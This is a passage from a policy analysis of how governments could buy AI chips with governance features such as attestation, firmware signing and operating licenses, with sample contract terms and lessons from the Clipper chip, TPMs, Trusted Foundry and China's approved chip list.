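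Control of the firmware matters more than control of the license, because whoever can replace the firmware may be able to remove the license check. Chipmakers normally hold the key that signs firmware. A contract can require that any update affecting a governance feature also carry the agency's signature. Waiting for that signature would leave chips exposed when a security fix is urgent, so the contract could let the chipmaker issue such fixes alone and give the agency's reviewers the code within days.

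If the chips have operating licenses, several parties could share the power to issue them, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when one party doesn't respond. The voting rule affects both how often license renewal fails and who can stop the chips. Suppose three parties hold keys and each is available 99% of the time, independently of the others. If all three must sign, renewal fails about 3% of the time and any one of them can stop the chips. If two signatures are enough, renewal fails about 0.03% of the time, and no single party can stop the chips or keep them running.

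Longer licenses make a late signature less harmful, but they also let a thief use a stolen chip for longer. A license is a small file, so staff could carry it into a facility with no internet connection. The agency can keep routine attestation inside the facility by running its own verifier there.

As CNAS points out, governments could leave the features switched off until they need them. An agency that dislikes licenses may accept only this version, but an attacker may still find a way to activate a dormant off-switch. The contract should therefore disclose every dormant feature and require the agency's own signature to turn it on. Secrecy would invite comparison with the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to listen to calls. Privacy objections and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use.

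### Testing before payment

Chipmakers generally do not design the protections in commercial chips to withstand well-resourced attackers with physical access, so the agency should withhold part of the payment until outsiders have tested the chips.

An independent laboratory can check the functions that have clear right answers, such as whether a chip identifies its firmware correctly. It should test production chips that the agency picks at random. If 300 of them pass without an error, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chips are faulty. That reasoning works for manufacturing defects but not for design flaws, which every chip shares. A red team, a group of experts hired to attack the product, should look for those flaws. The team should have the design documents, because a determined state may obtain them too. Giving it 20 chips to destroy would cost $500,000 at $25,000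 each, or 0.25% of a $200 million order.

CNAS also recommends bug bounties, and a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of existing AI chips. Bounties bring in people the agency would not have thought to hire. But an unclaimed prize is only weak evidence of security, because a foreign intelligence service that found a flaw would keep it secret.

The contract should set a separate pass mark for reliability. If each chip's enclosure raised a false alarm once in ten years, a machine with 8,000 chips would have more than two a day. Keeping the total to one a month would require an average of about 670 years between false alarms for each enclosure. An alarm that erases keys or disables the chip could interrupt a long training run, so in a guarded building it makes more sense for the alarm to alert an inspector and leave the chip running.

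Some flaws will appear only after payment. Firmware updates can repair some of them, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that flawed security hardware could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Few suppliers, and certainly no start-up, could insure a government against that. A more realistic remedy is for the agency to pay the security premium in installments and stop if a serious flaw goes unrepaired. In the earlier example of a $200 million order, it could spread the $50 million premium over three yearly payments, roughly matching a chip's working life.

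Suppliers will charge for taking on that risk. They will charge more if the agency can decide for itself what counts as a serious flaw, because that would bring back the hold-up problem that an advance commitment should solve. The contract should define a serious flaw before development begins and let the laboratory determine whether one exists.

### When the agency rents

Agencies often rent computing instead of buying chips. The cloud company then owns the chips and the agency is the outside party, so a feature that restricts the owner works in the agency's favor. A government's own interest is therefore closer to the purpose of chip governance when it rents than in any other form of purchase.

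The contract should require the chips to report directly to a verifier that the agency controls, because a summary from the cloud company would be a poor check on that company. It should also bind subcontractors, give inspectors access to the hardware and require notice before the provider changes chips or firmware. The agency has to test the chips at the scale of the job, since a successful test on one chip would be weak evidence about a cluster of a thousand. Ansari, drawing on work from 2024, reports that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread across several chips, although Nvidia planned to add this.

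Ordinary cloud security approvals don't fill this gap. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, a consultancy's guide for defense contractors, explains that cloud AI handling certain sensitive but unclassified defense information must meet the federal FedRAMP Moderate security baseline. That baseline covers the security of the provider's service as a whole and doesn't require any attestation from AI chips.

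### Current American rules

None of the main federal rules on buying AI requires chips to have features that restrict what their owners can do with them. The closest is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a provision of the annual defense act. It orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI the department acquires, and then to write those standards into contracts. The requirements will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, including cloud providers.

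The section's definition of covered technology lists source code, model weights, methods, data and evaluation software. It doesn't list chips, but it includes "all associated components", and the framework has to address tampering and counterfeit parts. The department could arguably use the framework to require attestation or tamper-evident hardware. An operating license held by an outsider would be much harder to justify, because the section is about protecting the department from theft and interference. The Secretary also has to weigh any new requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

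This route is unlikely to produce chip requirements soon. According to *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the law sets no deadline for the framework and requires only a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026. Elevate describes the framework as still unfinished after that date. Congress wanted it to build on CMMC, the department's existing cybersecurity program for contractors. In July the department suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due in November, after complaints about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, 2026, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*). The suspension does not cover Phase I self-assessments (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*). In September officials were still working through industry's comments on reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon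 pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

Other recent measures deal with different problems. Section 1512 of the same act required the department to write a security policy for its AI systems within 180 days. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers the cyber defense of government systems and voluntary early access to AI models. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted a contract clause on protecting data in large language models, but it was still a proposal in July (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The Pentagon's October guidance on buying AI concerns "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

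The Chip Security Act could eventually go further, since the draft CSIS describes would let officials mandate anti-tamper features or throttling within two years. For chips that stay in the United States, an American agency would still have to write the contract terms itself.

### A sample requirement

The following illustrative terms do not come from a real contract. They suit an 8,000-chip machine that a contractor runs for a government in a covertly adversarial setting.

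> On request, every AI chip must send the agency's verifier a signed report that identifies the chip and all the firmware it is running. The chip must reject firmware that lacks the supplier's signature, and any change to a governance feature must also carry the agency's signature. The enclosure must show lasting, visible signs if anyone opens it. Only the agency may hold a key that can stop the chip.

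| Acceptance test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| The laboratory loads one of two signed test versions of the firmware onto each of 300 randomly chosen chips, without telling the agency which | The verifier names the right version for all 300 |
| The laboratory tries to install firmware without the required signatures on the same chips | Every chip rejects it |
| The whole machine runs the agency's normal work for 30 days with attestation on | Work slows by no more than 2%, with at most one false tamper alarm |
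| A red team works on 20 chips for 90 days with the full design documents | The verifier accepts no false report, and inspectors pick out every opened enclosure from a mixed set |

The agency pays for the hardware when the machine passes all four tests. It pays the security premium over the following three years, as long as the supplier repairs within 90 days any serious flaw that the laboratory finds.

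## What earlier government purchases achieved

No government appears to have bought AI chips to spread governance features, so the evidence comes from other purchases, and it is mixed. American military orders helped turn the integrated circuit into a mass product within a decade, while federal orders for a telephone with a government-held encryption key had almost no effect on the market.

### Integrated circuits in the 1960s

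In 1962 the US government was almost the only customer for integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of silicon. The largest early users were the Air Force's Minuteman II missile and NASA's Apollo guidance computer. John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) gives each year's sales, prices and share sold for military and space use. The last column is calculated from the others.

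| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Average price | Military and space share | Private sales ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | $50.00 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | $31.60 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | $18.50 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | $8.33 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | $5.05 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | $3.32 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | $2.33 | 37% | 197 |

Government purchases rose from $4 million in 1962 to about $115 million in 1968, but the government's share of the market fell because private purchases grew faster. Private buyers wanted the same small, reliable circuits as the missile designers, and they started buying once the price was low enough.

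Public orders were only part of the cause. Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first integrated circuits with their own money. In 1964 Robert Noyce of Fairchild cut the price of some simple circuits below what they cost to make, hoping to attract commercial customers, as Leslie Berlin recounts in *The Man Behind the Microchip* (2005). The Army had backed a rival design called the Micro-Module, a block of stacked ceramic wafers, all tiny and of a fixed size, that each carried a component. Integrated circuits made it obsolete within a few years. The military was better at buying a product that companies had already invented than at predicting which design would win.

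Dividing sales by price gives rough volumes of 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. On those figures, the price fell by about 23% each time the industry's cumulative output doubled, partly because of Noyce's pricing and a shift to simpler products. If a new tamper-resistant enclosure followed the same curve, its unit cost would fall by more than half between the 1,000th unit and the 8,000th. An order the size of Britain's could therefore lower the extra cost of a new kind of part. It would reduce the cost of a security block printed on the same silicon as the rest of the chip by much less, because chipmakers already have decades of practice printing circuits.

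The resemblance to AI chips is otherwise poor. Governments are now minor customers, and a license check doesn't make a chip faster or smaller.

### The Trusted Foundry program

The Defense Department has been a small customer in the chip market. By 2021 governments accounted for about 1% of world chip sales, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. In 2004 the department began paying IBM for access to secure production lines in the United States because it needed chips from factories it could trust not to leak or alter its designs.

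The arrangement supplied trusted chips for more than a decade, as intended, but it did not create commercial demand for secure production or keep IBM in chip manufacturing. In 2015 IBM handed its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by Abu Dhabi, and agreed to pay it $1.5 billion to take them. The Government Accountability Office warned that year, in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, that relying on one company for leading-edge chips had left the Defense Department's future access uncertain. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its most advanced process because too few customers would have paid for it.

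The department's drawbacks as a customer, which the National Academies listed in 2024 as small volumes, long timelines and complex procurement, help explain why. A chipmaker has to set up separate paperwork, staff checks and production rules for orders that barely affect its revenue. A purchase of governable chips could easily run into the same problem. The contract terms that make a chip trustworthy, such as red-team access to design documents and agency signatures on firmware, also make the government a more demanding customer. An order the size of Britain's gives a large chipmaker little reason to accept them.

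The Trusted Foundry is better evidence about the government's bargaining power than about whether a security feature would spread. This is because a secure factory incurs extra costs with every batch, while a feature that is already in the design can go into every chip.

### Security chips in ordinary computers

A closer parallel is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip for computers. It stores keys and records which software the machine loaded at startup, so it can support remote attestation. In July 2007 the Defense Department's chief information officer told the whole department to buy new computers with a TPM, version 1.2 or higher, where available. The main aim was to protect data on lost laptops.

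Nearly all new Windows computers now have TPMs, but the department's purchases were probably too small to have caused this. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that the department had seven million computing devices. If it replaced a quarter of them each year, it bought 1.75 million, or about 0.65% of the roughly 270 million PCs sold worldwide in 2007. IBM, HP and Dell were also fitting TPMs to business machines before the order.

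Microsoft had far more influence and used it in stages. Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, could use a TPM for disk encryption but ran without one. From July 2016, Microsoft required manufacturers to include TPM 2.0 in new models of Windows 10 PCs and to switch it on. In 2021, fourteen years after the department's order, Windows 11 made TPM 2.0 an official requirement for installation. Many home users then discovered that their computer had no TPM 2.0 or, often, had one that was turned off.

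The 2007 order and Vista arrived within months of each other, so nobody can cleanly separate their early effects. The department probably gave PC makers one more reason to keep TPMs in their business PCs. The later spread of TPMs to home computers follows Microsoft's dates much more closely than the department's.

For AI chips, the equivalent of Microsoft would be a company whose refusal a chipmaker can't ignore, such as a large cloud provider that won't install chips without attestation. A government that can persuade one such company may achieve more than it could by placing its own order. The TPM is also a favorable case, since it costs little and mainly protects the computer's owner. Its adoption is not evidence that an operating license would succeed.

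The order's wording is worth copying because it said "or higher", so the department could move to the new version without rewriting its policy. Version 1.2 depended on SHA-1, a cryptographic function that researchers had already weakened in 2005, and computers that meet only that version don't qualify for Windows 11.

### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration tried and failed to use government purchasing to spread a feature that restricted the owner. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau's *Privacy on the Line* (1998) describes how officials, worried that wiretaps would stop working, persuaded the company to use the Clipper chip instead by promising government orders. Each Clipper chip had its own key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and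 decrypt the calls.

When the White House announced the Clipper plan in April 1993, it said the attorney general would buy several thousand of the devices. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000. In February 1994 the government made Clipper a voluntary federal standard, hoping that its own demand and its contractors' would make it the normal choice.

Private buyers bought very few of the devices. They could get encryption without a government key, some of it free, and an encrypted telephone protects a call only if the other person has a compatible one. Foreign customers had even less reason to want a device that American officials could unlock. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans, 80% opposed the chip after hearing what it did. Splitting the key did not reassure many people, since both halves stayed within the executive branch.

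The wiretap feature was unwelcome to honest customers, and it was also weak against cheaters. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could keep the encryption and defeat the wiretap. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected it. A cheater could try random blocks until one passed, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes by Blaze's estimate for the equipment he tested.

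Nvidia's David Reber cites the Clipper chip as a warning in his post against kill switches. The usual reply is that hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) don't need secret access. Attestation, location checks and operating licenses can work without exposing a customer's data, and outsiders can inspect an open design, whereas Clipper's encryption algorithm was classified.

That answers the complaint about eavesdropping, but only part of the complaint about control. The government never hid that Clipper gave it access. Buyers objected because someone else held a power over their telephones that they could not refuse, and a license gives someone a comparable power over a chip. The objection barely applies to attestation that the owner can switch on for a particular customer, but it still applies to a license whose keys are held by one government, however open the design is.

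### Green buildings in California

The best statistical evidence that public purchasing can change private behavior comes from construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly design. The rules did not apply to private developers. The study compared private use of LEED in those cities with that in similar cities without such a rule.

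Private developers adopted the LEED green-building standard more often in cities whose governments had committed to it, and more local architects and other building professionals qualified in the standard. Cities that pass green rules probably also have greener developers, so the study matched cities on observable characteristics, followed them over time and used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating cause from correlation. It also looked at neighboring cities without a rule of their own.

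Their explanation is that LEED had a coordination problem. Developers hesitated to try it because few architects knew it, and architects were reluctant to train in it without more demand from developers. City projects gave professionals a reason to learn it, and private clients could then hire them.

Some of this applies to governable AI chips. They need people to run attestation verifiers, inspect enclosures for tampering and attack the chips in a laboratory, and few people do this work for AI chips today. A public contract could pay for the first teams, and banks or cloud customers could hire them afterward. That would lower the cost of using the governance features even if it did not change the chip's price.

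AI chips differ greatly from green buildings, though. A developer can advertise a LEED building to tenants and may charge more rent, so the standard had private value from the start. Construction is also local, and one city's projects can occupy a noticeable share of its architects, whereas AI chips come from a few companies that sell worldwide. Matching also can't rule out every hidden difference between cities. The study makes a spillover plausible for features with some private value, but not for features that customers would pay to avoid.

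### China's approved list

China is using state purchasing to shape the AI chip market on a large scale, something the American and British governments have only discussed. Its goal is to replace foreign suppliers. On May 26, 2026, two state evaluation centers published the first list of AI chips to pass the country's "secure and reliable" assessment. They approved nine chips from seven makers, including Huawei and Alibaba, all at Level I and for three years (Li, 2026, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*). The list did not include Cambricon, often called China's Nvidia, or Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin.

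The assessment is at least as much about who controls the supply as about security features. *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (Tao, 2026), an analysis of a later list, explains that the criteria for the top grade, Level III, include whether the key stages of design and production take place in China, whether the supplier has the rights to its technology and whether supplies can continue. They also include the disclosure of known risks and support after the sale. These criteria concern dependence on foreigners, and none of them would let an outside party check or limit what the chip's owner does.

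Only some public bodies must buy from such lists. For operating systems, the Finance Ministry's *关于印发《操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023年版）》的通知* (2023) makes the assessment compulsory for party and government bodies at township level and above, and for public institutions that support them. Other public buyers may leave it out. A supplier only has to promise in its bid that the product complies, and the buyer checks on delivery. The notice doesn't cover AI chips. According to World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*, people in the market widely treat the AI chip approvals as the definitive catalogue for government agencies, central state-owned companies and other state-linked customers.

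The effect of the list is hard to isolate because other measures also push buyers toward domestic chips. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* cites a November 2025 Reuters report of a directive requiring new state-funded data centers to use domestic chips. A separate list for ministries and state companies included both Huawei and Cambricon (Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*). American export controls had already made Nvidia's best chips difficult to obtain.

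So far the market shows little sign of following the May list in particular. A month after the list appeared, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that Cambricon was set to dominate domestic AI servers alongside Huawei, even though only Huawei had made the list. World Trade Scanner notes that commercial cloud companies care more about performance, software, availability and cost. Factories also can't yet make enough domestic chips. Suppliers seem to want the approval, though. According to Tao, another announcement had added Kunlunxin's M100 at Level I and Huawei's Ascend 950 at Level II by October. Kunlunxin may just have submitted its chip later, so this is only a hint.

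Chinese state demand is large enough to matter. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, recently sought about 5,248 AI servers in one tender, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, 2026). At eight chips per server, a common arrangement, that is about 42,000 chips, or five times the British order. But public bodies do not always buy Chinese chips. In November, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that a national supercomputing center was still obtaining Nvidia products.

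China also has the beginnings of a specification that a governance purchase could use. The Cybersecurity Association of China's *数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025) is a voluntary standard for data center AI chips, drafted with Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's chip company and others. A chip that meets it must have a unique identity, reject altered firmware and block rollback to older versions. The standard recommends an identity certificate and a trusted execution environment but doesn't require them. A national standards committee adopted a guide covering the same seven areas as the standard in January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted Network Security Standard Practice Guide* (2026)).

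These features protect the owner, and the association's standard contains no operating license, usage meter or location check. It does show that competing chipmakers can agree on some of the parts that remote attestation needs. If Beijing, for whatever reason, required chips to meet the standard to get on its approved list, it would make the first large public purchase of chips with those parts.

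### How a purchase fails

A purchase can deliver working chips on time and still fail to create a market for them. The cases suggest five ways this happens, and an official could notice most of them before the final payment.

| Failure | Where it happened | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| A government-only product | The Trusted Foundry's secure production lines | The supplier's plans for its main product don't include the feature |
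| Too little volume | The Defense Department's 2007 TPM order | Suppliers offer what they already sell and decline to develop anything |
| Distrust of the buyer | The Clipper chip | Private customers ask for a written promise that their chips lack the feature |
| A standard fixed too early | The Army's Micro-Module | Suppliers ask for exemptions so that they can offer newer designs |
| Protection of favored suppliers | China's approved list | The rules ask more about where a chip comes from than about what it does |

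Officials can check whether a bidder is offering a government-only product by asking which of its other chips will have the feature and whether the feature will be on when those chips ship. The second question matters because TPM sales figures included TPMs that nobody had turned on. A supplier that answers "none" to the first question may still deserve the contract, but the agency should value the purchase only for its own use of the chips.

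The agency can most easily test whether its order is large enough before the tender, by asking each chipmaker how large an order would have to be for the company to change its main design. If the answers are in the billions of dollars, the agency needs partners, a start-up that is still designing its chip, or a cheaper feature. A tender with only one bidder is a later sign of the same problem, and IBM's exit shows that even a willing supplier may leave.

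Distrust is harder for an agency to notice, because its own staff tend to trust it. Clipper's designers had a real order, a federal standard and a willing manufacturer, and still misjudged the customers. An agency could pay a market research firm to ask banks, hospitals and foreign cloud companies what discount they would want on a chip with the feature, and to repeat the survey naming different key holders. If the discount disappears when an independent body holds the keys, customers object to the government. If it remains, they object to the feature itself, and a better key arrangement won't change their minds.

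A standard can also come too late, since suppliers can't build to a specification that keeps changing. The TPM order's "or higher" wording partly solved this because an industry group was already writing the next version. Nobody has settled on a first version of a tamper-resistance standard for AI chips, so a contract that prescribed one enclosure design today would run much the same risk as the Army did.

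A small budget matters more to a local start-up than to Nvidia, which gives governments a reason to favor domestic suppliers. But a feature that only protected companies offer will reach only their customers, and foreign governments may suspect that the security requirement is a trade barrier. China's list gives them some reason to think so. A practical test is whether a foreign chip with exactly the same features could pass. If it couldn't, the purchase may still build up an industry, but other countries' chipmakers have no reason to copy the feature.

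Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Pooling orders with allies increases volume but involves more governments that private customers may distrust. A flexible specification avoids committing to a bad design, but it makes suppliers less certain of being paid, so they ask for a higher premium.
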